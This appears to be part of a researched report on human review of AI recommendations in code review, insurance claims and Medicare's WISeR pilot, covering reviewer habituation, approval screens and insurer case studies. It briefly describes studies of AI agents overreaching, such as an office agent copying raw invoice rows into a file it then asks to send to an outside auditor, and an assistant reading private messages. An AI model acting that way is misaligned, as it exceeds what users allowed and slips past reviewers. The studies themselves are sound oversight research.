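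Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into tenths by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. Approval rose from 27.9% in the least experienced tenth to 42.4% in the most experienced, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews contained comments but no decision. Between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, approval rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Over time, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

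Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code, down from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes the time a submission waits before anyone opens it, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend longer reading.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the software deserves more trust. A growing backlog may have delayed reviews and pushed reviewers towards approval. Or habituation may have led reviewers to check less carefully after many good experiences.

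Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But a reviewer who approves a change has less to write about. Comments would also fall if the code had improved and people read it as closely as before. All four main AI agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the study has no direct measure of code quality.

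Some evidence suggests that better code doesn't fully explain the rise in approval of the AI's changes. Approval followed a reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date, although the two rise together and are hard to separate when the median reviewer had only 17 reviews. The AI's submissions didn't get smaller, so reviewers weren't simply getting easier ones. In the same projects, approval of changes written by humans fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which rules out a general drift towards leniency but leaves open the possibility that the AI improved.

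Claims review works in much the same way, but reviewers at insurers get less feedback. Programmers often find out that they approved bad code when the program breaks. A doctor who approves a wrong denial rarely hears about it, because so few patients appeal. After many approvals, the software can therefore seem more reliable to the doctor than it is.

The numbers from code review probably don't carry over to claims review. Even the most experienced code reviewers approved fewer than half of the submissions. If an insurer's reviewers already accept 95% of recommendations, the approval rate can't rise much, and habituation would have to show up elsewhere, such as in shorter reading times.

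### What the reviewer sees on the screen

Reviewers can't check evidence that the screen leaves out. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared four approval screens by having 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on requests from an AI agent doing office work. In one scenario, a user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent copied raw invoice rows into the file.

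Each volunteer used one screen, and half the requests were unsafe. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire where higher scores mean more demanding work.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
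| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| The same facts as the log, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Showing more evidence slowed decisions, which took more than twice as long with the log as with the short description. The organized screen briefly stated what the action would do and linked to the earlier steps behind it. Decisions took about 5 seconds less with this screen than with the log (the 95% interval runs from almost nothing to 11 seconds). An insurer that shows reviewers more evidence should therefore expect longer reviews, though arranging the evidence well may save some of that time.

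The organized screen may also have improved decisions, but this is less certain because only 20 people used each screen. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

The increase in refusals of legitimate requests looks small partly because half the requests were unsafe. If only 50 in 1,000 were unsafe and the rates stayed the same, reviewers using the organized screen would approve about 12 unsafe requests, compared with about 28 with the short description, but they would refuse about 135 legitimate requests instead of 79. That difference in refusals could be due to chance, and reviewers may well behave differently when unsafe requests are rare. Hossain and colleagues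 expect habituation to be the main danger in that case.

The statements on the organized screen were always correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, and they want a study that uses deliberately incorrect summaries.

Asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who approved every action themselves allowed 40% of these seven. Another group decided on ten actions, including all seven that overreached, while software handled eight routine ones. This group allowed 46% of the seven.

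A third group wrote rules in advance for when the assistant should act, ask or never act. They received about 11 requests each and allowed 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This comparison is less reliable because their own rules determined which requests they saw. Including the time spent writing rules, they took 129 seconds, against 142 for people who were asked to approve every action, and the difference could be chance. Eighteen requests are too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't show what fewer requests would do for someone who handles hundreds. But an insurer can't assume that sending reviewers fewer claims will make them check each one better.

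### Cigna's PxDx

The health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". ProPublica reported in 2023 that the system checks each test or procedure against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. If they don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. PxDx is much simpler than the AI models insurers use now, but the human approval step works the same way. Many states require a doctor to review medical denials, and at Cigna a doctor signed them.

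According to former employees, the doctors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said. Company documents show an average of 1.2 seconds per denial. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, about 40 hours of work at that rate. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

Proper review would have needed far more staff. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials made over two months would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 70 doctors.

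Reviewing each claim in the usual way might also have cost more than the denials saved. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, which it went on to do. It estimated that this would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. But former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. Refusing the test would save money only if each review cost less than about $135.

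Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports a later statement in which the company added that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

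Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built the system, argued that it only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. If the list is correct and the codes are enough to decide a claim, a doctor may add little by reading the file, but then the signature adds nothing either. State laws require a doctor because the codes aren't always enough. Van Terheyden's test, for example, was justified, but someone had to read his medical record to establish that.

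Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go forward in part because Cigna's terms call for a doctor to evaluate medical need. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge also found that three plaintiffs couldn't claim that Cigna's PxDx algorithm had denied their treatment.

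Another plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated August 12, so two plaintiffs remained. The parties were still gathering evidence on August 24, according to another *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and the parties had agreed to share depositions with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. The California court had not yet decided whether the reviews were lawful.

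### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Cigna used scorecards to track how many cases a doctor cleared. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, decides how long Medicare Advantage plans will pay for nursing-home care after a hospital stay. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates the length of stay by comparing each patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients. Former NaviHealth staff describe pressure to agree with the software.

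In a series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) describe a process in which a case manager gathers the records, runs the algorithm and recommends either more care or an end to payment. A doctor then makes the final decision.

According to internal documents, case managers had to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the algorithm's prediction in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. One case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in a busy week. If the algorithm predicted 17 days for each of 27 patients, the total would be 459 days and the 1% margin would be less than 5 days. If one patient needed an extra week, the case manager would miss the target unless others left early. Former case managers said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork,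 which she blamed on her caseload.

The doctor's review should have caught cases where the prediction didn't suit the patient. But in 2021, staff complained that a doctor kept overturning their recommendations for more care. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Staff had flagged two patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics when the algorithm indicated they could go home.

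A target like this also affects what reaches the doctor. If a case manager decides not to ask for more days, the doctor gets a file with a recommendation to end payment and may agree in good faith. The doctor's override rate would then be low even if the prediction was often wrong.

UnitedHealth told STAT that NaviHealth doesn't use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so. It said medical directors make adverse decisions based on Medicare's criteria. NaviHealth said the 1% target was one of several measures and didn't apply to any individual patient's care. A senior manager said the company was unaware of the complaints about antibiotics or about a doctor who didn't read reports.

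The estate of Gene Lokken and other patients sued UnitedHealth in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in 2023. The court threw out several of their state-law claims but allowed the breach of contract claims, because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to hand over records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. The company must also produce its AI review board's documents on nH Predict, but not the source code.

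A Senate report cited in the order found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict. The increase alone doesn't show that the tool caused it or that the extra denials were wrong. The records on pay and discipline could show more directly whether staff were free to disagree with the tool.

In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of September 1 let UnitedHealth amend its answer, extended a deadline for expert evidence by a month and told the parties to propose changes to the other deadlines, so those dates may have changed. The court had not yet decided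 whether nH Predict took the place of doctors.

### What adjusters say about their work

Claims adjusters complain that AI gives them more to fix. Taylor (2026), in *You Know Who Really Hates AI*, interviewed Ahmad Jackson, whose former employer began using AI to take first reports of losses. The software misclassified many claims, which adjusters then had to send to the right department. It also invented details in its summaries, and when Jackson unknowingly repeated these to claimants or their lawyers, they blamed him. Sandy Avina, a former adjuster who is now a consultant, described how a smudge on a lawyer's document can lead the software to invent something and the insurer to pay the wrong amount.

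An insurer that measures only the time adjusters spend reviewing recommendations would miss much of their work, such as rerouting claims and calming angry lawyers.

Taylor's article also reports an analysis by Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. Among adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI, 98% were critical of it. By comparison, 53% of AI comments across all occupations appeared under "cons", according to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*.

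The figure doesn't measure how many adjusters have these problems. People choose whether to write a Glassdoor review, so the reviews aren't representative, as Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) points out. The 98% also leaves out everyone who reviewed an employer without mentioning AI, perhaps because it caused them no trouble.

Fear of losing their jobs gives adjusters another reason to dislike AI. Employment in the occupation fell 21% between May 2025 and May 2026, and Glassdoor economist Chris Martin told Taylor that reviews become more hostile to AI when workers expect layoffs. Carrier Management (2026) lists fear of replacement among the causes of the criticism, along with pressure to use the tools and lower quality of work. Jackson himself finds AI helpful for small administrative tasks, such as extending a customer's car rental.

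### When only the hard cases are left

If software handles the easy claims, adjusters spend the whole day on difficult ones. *The Adjuster's Year Ahead* (Hashish, 2026) describes AI taking over intake, summaries and minor claims, while adjusters check its analyses and defend their own judgment in serious injury cases.

Automating the easy claims can make a reasonable quota impossible to meet without rushing. Suppose an adjuster handles 30 claims a day, of which 21 are easy and take 6 minutes each and 9 are hard and take 30 minutes each, for a total of 6.6 hours. Once software handles the easy claims, the adjuster can check only 13 hard ones in the same time. If the insurer keeps the quota at 30, the adjuster has about 13 minutes for each hard claim instead of 30, but throughput looks unchanged.

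A harder mix of claims may also keep reviewers alert. In the earlier confidence-routing example, 7% of all recommendations were wrong, compared with 27% of those that scored below 0.85. A reviewer who finds an error in about one file in four is less likely to stop looking than one who finds an error in about one in 14. To get this benefit, the insurer has to lower the quota when it removes the easy claims.

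### Signs that a review is real

An insurer can get the time per case from its own logs. Very short times are the most informative, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Long times prove less, because a reviewer can leave a file open during a phone call. An average can hide very short reviews. If half of all reviews take 10 seconds and the rest nearly 8 minutes, the average is about 4 minutes. The full spread of times is more useful, as is a record of whether the reviewer opened the documents on which the decision depends.

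The override rate is hard to interpret for a whole department, but it is more useful for comparing reviewers who draw cases at random from the same queue. If most of them change 5% of recommendations and one changes 0.5%, differences in their cases become less likely to explain the gap as they review more cases. The insurer should recheck a sample of cases from that reviewer and from the others to find out who is right.

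Yu and colleagues also suggest a second check when one reviewer approves many submissions in a row. The insurer has to choose the length of the run carefully. A reviewer who rightly changes 5% of recommendations still has about an 8% chance of approving the next 50 in a row, so a run of 50 is weak evidence of a problem. The chance of approving the next 100 is only 0.6%.

None of these figures measures the catch rate. To measure it, the insurer has to plant wrong recommendations and withdraw them before they take effect. At ten minutes each, 50 planted cases a month would take a team a little over eight hours to review. If reviewers caught 20 of the 50, the true catch rate would probably lie between 28% and 54%. That range is precise enough to judge the team, but each person would review too few planted cases to be judged individually.

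The planted errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. Some could pair a complete and accurate file with a wrong summary, which reviewers can catch only by opening the file. The insurer could also mix in old cases with recommendations known to be right, to see how often reviewers change correct recommendations. In an approval process like the one ProPublica describes at Cigna, doctors would have failed the wrong-summary test however conscientious they were, because they had no patient records to compare with the software's answer.

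## What insurers report about speed and accuracy

Insurers publish far more about how fast their AI handles claims than about how often it is wrong. Allianz, a German insurer that operates in almost 70 countries, has given one of the more detailed accounts of a system in which a human makes the final decision. The system, Project Nemo, handles claims for spoiled food in Australia.

### How Project Nemo handles a claim

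When a storm cuts the power, many households lose the food in their fridges at once. Home contents policies typically cover this loss. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, published in March 2026, reports that 95% of these claims are for AUD 500 or less.

Nemo went live in July 2025. It consists of seven AI agents, programs that each do one part of the job. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* explains them using an imaginary customer, Laura, who loses AUD 250 worth of food in a 20-hour power cut in Adelaide and files a claim online.

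| Agent | What it does with Laura's claim |
|---|---|
| Planner | Starts the workflow and receives the proposed payment |
| Cyber | Oversees data security |
| Coverage | Checks that her policy covers food spoiled in severe weather |
| Weather | Checks that there was a weather event matching the claim |
| Fraud | Looks for signs of fraud |
| Payout | Works out the amount |
| Audit | Reviews the process and summarizes the agents' decisions |

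A claims professional receives the summary and decides whether to pay. Allianz says this final human review comes less than five minutes after Laura files her claim.

Allianz doesn't say how long the review takes, or whether the reviewer sees the policy, the weather record and Laura's own account as well as the summary. With only the summary, the reviewer could do little more than confirm that the agents' findings were consistent. Coverage and weather are easy to check against the policy and the weather record. Whether Laura lost AUD 250 worth of food is much harder to check, and the reviewer may have no better evidence about that than the software does.

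### Where the remaining time goes

In November 2025, Allianz said that these claims used to take four days or more. In March 2026, it said that the time for the whole process for claims under AUD 500 had fallen from around seven days to less than one. Maria Janssen, an Allianz executive, put the reduction at 80%. An 80% reduction would bring four days down to about 19 hours, but seven days only to about 34 hours, which is more than a day, so the two accounts probably use different baselines. Allianz doesn't say how many claims the figures cover or whether the times are averages.

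Allianz Australia (2026) was more cautious. When it won an industry award in April, it described Nemo as "piloted in Australia" and said it could cut times by around 80%. Insurance News' *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says* also calls Nemo a pilot, but reports the 80% cut as already achieved. It seems best to treat the figure as a company estimate.

Even so, the process with human approval is clearly much faster than the old manual one. The agents account for very little of the remaining time. If a claim takes 19 hours, their five minutes are less than 0.5% of that time, and doubling their speed would save Laura two or three minutes.

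The rest of the time goes on waiting for a reviewer, the review itself and the payment. Allianz doesn't break this down, so it isn't clear how much of the delay comes from human approval. A claim filed at nine in the evening may wait until morning for a reviewer, but a bank transfer can take hours no matter who or what approves the claim.

Thomas Baach of Allianz Technology said the manual process was slow because claims staff concentrated on more complex claims after a disaster. The food claims therefore spent most of those four days waiting. Nemo does the routine checks and leaves adjusters a short decision. Allianz might have achieved some of the same improvement by giving small claims their own staff, in which case comparing Nemo with the old process overstates the AI's contribution.

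The wait could also return after a large enough storm. If 3,000 food claims arrived together and each review took two minutes, five people would need two and a half working days to review them all, however fast the agents were.

### Whether a person approves every payment

According to Allianz's November 2025 account, a person makes the payment decision on every claim. Janssen says that "by design, payout decisions are never automated."

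The March 2026 account is less clear about which decisions need human approval. It says that human oversight "remains decisive", but its example is that the system escalates potential rejections to experienced claims handlers. That could mean that staff must approve only adverse decisions, but it could equally mean that ordinary staff approve every payment and pass doubtful claims to senior colleagues.

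Allianz's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says that oversight depends on risk and can range from full human control to various degrees of supervision. Janssen calls having a human in the loop a core principle "across all our AI applications". Yet Allianz pays many German pet insurance claims with no human step, so the phrase evidently doesn't always mean that a person approves each claim.

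Nemo most likely started with a person approving every payment and still works that way, since Allianz hasn't withdrawn the earlier statement. But a reader who knew only the March account could reasonably conclude otherwise.

If a person had to approve only adverse decisions, most customers wouldn't wait for a reviewer, and nobody would check the payments. Allianz might find that acceptable for claims this small. Suppose a five-minute review costs AUD 5, the average payment is AUD 250, and reviewers catch half of the payments that Allianz shouldn't make. The reviews would pay for themselves only if more than 4% of the recommended payments were wrong.

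### Pet and travel insurance

Allianz's German pet insurance pays some claims without a person's approval. Customers upload a vet's invoice, and software reads it, checks details such as the date and policy number, and compares them with the policy. If the result is uncertain, the software sends the claim to a person. In 2025, software processed 49.7% of claims from start to finish, and Allianz paid simple claims within a few hours.

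The pet insurance figure is close to the "hours" that Allianz sometimes quotes for Nemo, but this doesn't show that human approval adds little time for customers. A vet's invoice records what the treatment cost, whereas spoiled food may leave no paperwork, so the two products carry different fraud risks. Pet claims also arrive fairly steadily, while power cuts produce thousands of claims at once. The pet insurance figure covers only simple claims, and there is no figure for the half that people had to handle.

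Pet claims can take a few hours even when they are fully automated, which suggests that Nemo wouldn't pay instantly without a reviewer either.

Travel Weekly's *AI is shortening Allianz's insurance claims process* reports that the average claim at Allianz Partners, Allianz's travel and assistance business, now takes four days, down from 19. The company processes 71% of claims within 12 hours, and the fastest payments take six hours. AI reviews most claims and recommends them for approval, but the article doesn't say whether a person has to approve each one.

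Waits vary widely between customers. If 71% of claims take between 6 and 12 hours and the overall average is four days, the other 29% must take about 13 days on average. This assumes that Allianz measured both figures over the same claims and in the same way. Some customers in the slower group may have taken a long time to send documents.

Allianz processes 71% of the travel claims within 12 hours, but only 65% are eligible for automation. If both percentages refer to the same claims, at least 6% of claims were processed within 12 hours even though software couldn't handle them alone.

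Future travel figures may reflect a smaller workforce. Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026) reported in July that Allianz Partners planned the cuts as part of its move to AI. The report doesn't show how many of those jobs involve reviewing claims. If many do, customers could lose some of the time the software saved them, because fewer people would handle the claims that still need a person.

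### Other insurers' speed figures

Lemonade, an American insurer that sells mainly through its app, reports faster payments than Allianz. Quartr's *Lemonade (LMND) Investor presentation summary* says the company automates more than half of its claims and pays more than half instantly. It spends about 6% of premiums on handling claims. Its customer numbers rose by 1.2 million while its headcount fell by 6%.

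The claims Lemonade pays instantly are presumably the ones its software finds easiest, and the summary gives no times for the rest.

A high share of fast claims isn't necessarily due to AI. *AI-Enhanced Business Process Automation* (Khayatbashi, Sjölind and colleagues, 2025) reports that If P&C, a Nordic property and casualty insurer, handles half of its more than 1.4 million yearly claims within 24 hours of a claim being reported. The paper doesn't attribute this speed to AI. A broken phone screen may need little investigation whatever system an insurer uses, so a company with many such claims will look fast.

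| Insurer and product | Human step | Time before AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz, spoiled food, Australia | A person decides on payment, by the 2025 account | 4 days or more, or about 7 | Less than 1 day |
| Allianz, pets, Germany | None for 49.7% of claims | Not given | A few hours for simple claims |
| Allianz Partners, travel | Unclear | 19 days on average | 4 days on average |
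| Lemonade | Over half of claims automated | Not given | Instant for over half of claims |

None of these companies reports comparing the same kind of claim with and without human approval. The before-and-after figures for food and travel claims show the combined effect of everything that changed, including the software, the staff's priorities and possibly the weather.

Allianz could show how much time Nemo's human approval step adds without running an experiment, by publishing when each summary was ready, when a reviewer opened it, when the reviewer decided and when the claim was paid. The effect on errors is harder to measure. Allianz could pay a random selection of the recommended claims without review, and have an independent checker examine both those and the reviewed claims. It would need about 3,800 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from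 3% to 2%. That may be feasible, since Allianz talks about processing thousands of food spoilage claims after a disaster.

### What insurers say about accuracy

The same accounts give no error rates, either for the software's recommendations or for the final decisions. They also give no override rates.

Allianz managers have dashboards that compare Nemo's output with the actual outcome of each claim, so that they can spot deviations early. The dashboards help them notice a sudden change, such as the weather agent starting to reject genuine storms. But when the outcome is a decision by someone who has already seen the recommendation, the dashboards measure agreement with Nemo rather than accuracy.

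Another Allianz tool, Insurance Copilot, leaves more of the work to people. Allianz says the tool summarizes car and property claims, points out discrepancies between invoices and the accident description, and suggests next steps. A claims handler verifies the information and makes every decision about coverage and payment. Allianz launched the tool in Austria in 2024 and reports preliminary estimates of higher productivity and less overpayment, but gives no figures for either.

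Allianz says the Copilot also helps customers get the full value of their cover, which may well be true. But if an insurer measured only the drop in overpayments, it would count wrongly refused claims as savings.

*AI-Based Claims Handling* (Winder, Hommel and Hildebrand, 2025), a working paper from the University of St. Gallen, gives accuracy figures for language models, though not for a working approval gate. The researchers compared the models with insurance clerks on standard exam cases, tested them on simulated claims in four areas of insurance, and compared their assessments of real claims with those of an expert claims administrator. The models took seconds, were close to perfect on simple claims and reached up to 94% accuracy on complex ones, often beating the human benchmarks.

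These results are much better than those in InsClaimBench, where models got at most 80% of payment decisions right. However, the claims and models differed, and "up to 94%" is a best result. An insurer therefore can't assume that an error rate from a published test applies to its own claims. Winder and colleagues tested the models' assessments, so their results don't show what a clerk would have done after seeing those assessments.

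A model can also score well by imitating past decisions. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained one on millions of old warranty claims. It recommends a corrective action from a description of the fault and is meant to speed up adjusters' decisions. They judged the recommendations partly by how similar they were in meaning to the actions recorded in past claims, and partly by human ratings. Similarity is a reasonable test of whether the model has learned the company's practice. However, if adjusters used to approve an unnecessary repair, a model that recommends the same repair will score well on similarity.

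*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype for reading medical records in claims files. It says the economic case still requires a rigorous comparison of costs and cycle times with manual work. It also calls for research on when a person should step in because a confidence score is low or a file is complex.

### A field study at If P&C

Khayatbashi and three colleagues followed an AI system in daily use at If P&C. Two of the four researchers worked for the insurer, and a third had ties to both the insurer and Stockholm University. Stockholm University's *Research project AI-Driven Insurance Transformation* lists the study as a conference paper published by Springer Nature.

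The insurer used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to search claims handlers' notes and claim descriptions for certain "claim parts" that need special treatment. The company keeps these parts confidential. Handlers normally spot them while working on a file and report them, and a specialist investigator decides whether to open a case. The insurer wanted to find more of them because missing one costs it money. The system doesn't decide payments.

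In tests against investigators' labels, the final version found 81% of the claim parts when working from an English translation and 69% when working in Finnish. The company estimated that its handlers found 70%. About a fifth of the software's flags in the English test were wrong, which the insurer accepted because investigators would filter them out.

The software then ran alongside the handlers for five months in one line of business. Out of 3,743 claims, the handlers flagged 68 and the software flagged 1,034. Investigators opened cases on only 26:

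- 18 that both the handlers and the software had flagged
- 5 that only the software had flagged
- 3 that only the handlers had flagged

The software produced about 15 times as many flags, but it added only five cases to the 21 that the handlers had found. The company had too few investigators to follow up the remaining flags. The investigators had always picked out the most important reports, and the software gave them far more to choose from. An insurer that used AI ahead of a human approval step without adding reviewers could have the same problem.

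The study can't show how many of the 1,034 flags were right. Business experts at the company said that 28% of claims was about the share they expected, but a plausible total doesn't mean the software picked the right claims. The 28% figure also conflicts with the company's estimate that its handlers found 70% of claim parts. If that estimate was right, the handlers' 68 flags would mean that only about 97 claims were affected, and most of the software's flags would be false alarms. If the experts were right about the 28%, the handlers were finding about 7% of affected claims.

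The test results also point to many false alarms. Roughly half of the test claims contained a claim part, and the software wrongly flagged about one in five of those that didn't. If it had done the same in daily use, where far fewer claims contain one, well over half of its flags would have been wrong. Even if there had been enough investigators to check the flags, they would have spent much of their time dismissing false ones. A newer model would probably do better.

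Khayatbashi and colleagues conclude that the AI reduced the handlers' manual workload, but their own description doesn't support this, because the handlers still looked for claim parts as before. The study also didn't measure how long investigators spent on each flag, so it can't show how much work the software added for them.

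## Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot adds a review that most of the doctors involved never had to go through before, whereas Allianz and If P&C used AI for work their staff were already doing. The pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It started with 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A different technology company reviews requests in each state. KFF expects the pilot to cover about 207,500 patients in its first year, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

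Lawmakers complained in a June letter published by Rep. Suzan DelBene's office (2026) that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, had released no comprehensive data on the pilot. Many of the details about the pilot come from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group critical of it, obtained by suing CMS.

### How a request moves through the pilot

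CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the steps for handling a request. A doctor's office sends the request either to the contractor or to the regional company that processes Medicare claims, which forwards it to the contractor. The contractor first checks that the pilot covers the service, the doctor and the patient, and that details such as the Medicare number are valid. If any of these checks fails, the contractor can dismiss the request without considering whether the patient needs the treatment.

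Software and clinicians then compare the patient's records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. The contractors have described the software's part only briefly. In New Jersey, Genzeon uses technology to check whether a request is complete. The Ohio contractor trained its AI tools on the similar task of finding specific information in patients' charts, according to Innovaccer's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), a presentation to the state's medical association.

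If the records meet the rules, the contractor approves the request. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes automatic approval as the aim wherever possible. A licensed clinician must review a request before the contractor can refuse it, which makes this an adverse-only gate, where only refusals require human review. According to CMS, the contractors employ these clinicians.

The contractor then sends a decision letter with a tracking number, which the doctor needs for the bill. The number comes from Medicare's computer system, and the regional claims processor has to request it for the contractor. The system runs in batches and can take 24 to 36 hours. An approval lasts 120 days.

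CMS expects contractors to decide within three days, or within two if a delay could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. This 72-hour target is shorter than the seven days Medicare Advantage plans have. But it covers only the contractor's part, so a request that goes through the claims processor can take longer.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as many times as necessary, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. Appealing is harder because the doctor must first warn the patient that Medicare may not pay, then provide the treatment, submit a claim and wait for Medicare to deny it. Someone therefore has to risk an unpaid bill before the appeal can start.

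A doctor can also skip the request and treat the patient straight away. The claims processor then holds the bill while the contractor asks for medical records. The doctor has 45 days to send them, and the contractor must decide within three days of receiving them. A clinician reviews every such claim, including those the contractor goes on to pay, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. Skipping the request spares the patient the wait, but the doctor may wait weeks for the money and may never get it.

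### How Medicare pays the contractors

Contractors earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse a request. For each refusal that qualifies:

- payment = typical Medicare spending on the service × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount is the share of claims for that service that Medicare denied as not medically necessary in the same state in 2025. It keeps contractors from earning money on savings Medicare was already making. Suppose Medicare typically spends $1,000 on a service and the discount is 4%. The contractor then earns up to $240 for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

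The quality multiplier depends on the percentage of available quality points a contractor earns for measures such as accuracy and timeliness. A contractor gets its full payment if it earns at least 85% of the points, 95% of the payment if it earns 60% to 84%, and 90% if it earns less. EFF objects that this penalty is small. In the example, the worst possible score costs the contractor $24 per refusal, which it could make up by issuing about 11% more refusals that qualify for payment.

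CMS has other safeguards. A contractor gets only one payment per patient and service, however many times the doctor resubmits, and must cover the cost of every review. It gets nothing if it approves a resubmission within 120 days, and must return the payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a contractor from the pilot.

The rules on resubmissions and appeals work only when someone challenges a refusal. If the doctor gives up, a wrong refusal earns the contractor as much as a right one unless an audit finds it. The contractor also decides resubmissions and forfeits its payment if it approves one. The cost of repeated reviews gives it some reason to approve, but if each review cost $50, the contractor could review the same request four times and still make money on the refusal.

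None of this proves that money influenced any decision. But WISeR's payments probably outweigh the mild incentive to approve doubtful requests that normally exists when only adverse decisions need human approval.

### How long decisions took

Most of the timing evidence covers the first four months. EFF has published status reports that the claims processors sent to CMS. Hanson's November 2026 Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, quotes letters from CMS to four of the contractors. The *Snapshot Report* from Senator Maria Cantwell's office presents figures from hospitals in Washington state. West's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* relays what the Texas contractor, Cohere Health, told the state's medical association.

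| Place | Date or period in 2026 | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two contractors | January | A significant number of requests missed the 72-hour target | EFF |
| New Jersey | February 6 | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days | Hanson |
| Arizona | February 27 | The contractor had sent no decision letters | Hanson |
| One request, state not given | First few months | No answer for 83 days | EFF |
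| Texas | March | Most requests made online got approval in real time | West |
| 16 Washington hospitals | April | Procedures took 4 to 8 weeks instead of about 2 | Senator Maria Cantwell's office |
| University of Washington hospitals | April | Responses took 15 to 20 days on average | Senator Maria Cantwell's office |

The 83-day wait shows how badly the process could fail, but it is only one case, so we can't tell from it how common such failures were. The New Jersey figure is stronger evidence because it covers hundreds of cases. However, those cases were waiting for letters, so the contractor may already have decided some of them.

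The report on the Washington survey describes the increase from two weeks to between four and eight weeks as time to approval in one place and time to complete the procedure in another. The second description makes more sense because these services mostly needed no approval before 2026. On that reading, the pilot added two to six weeks. The University of Washington's 15 to 20 days would account for two or three of those weeks, and resubmissions and rebooked appointments could account for more.

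The hospitals, which earn money from these procedures, reported their own figures, and Cantwell opposes the pilot. Still, the CMS letters independently describe similar problems.

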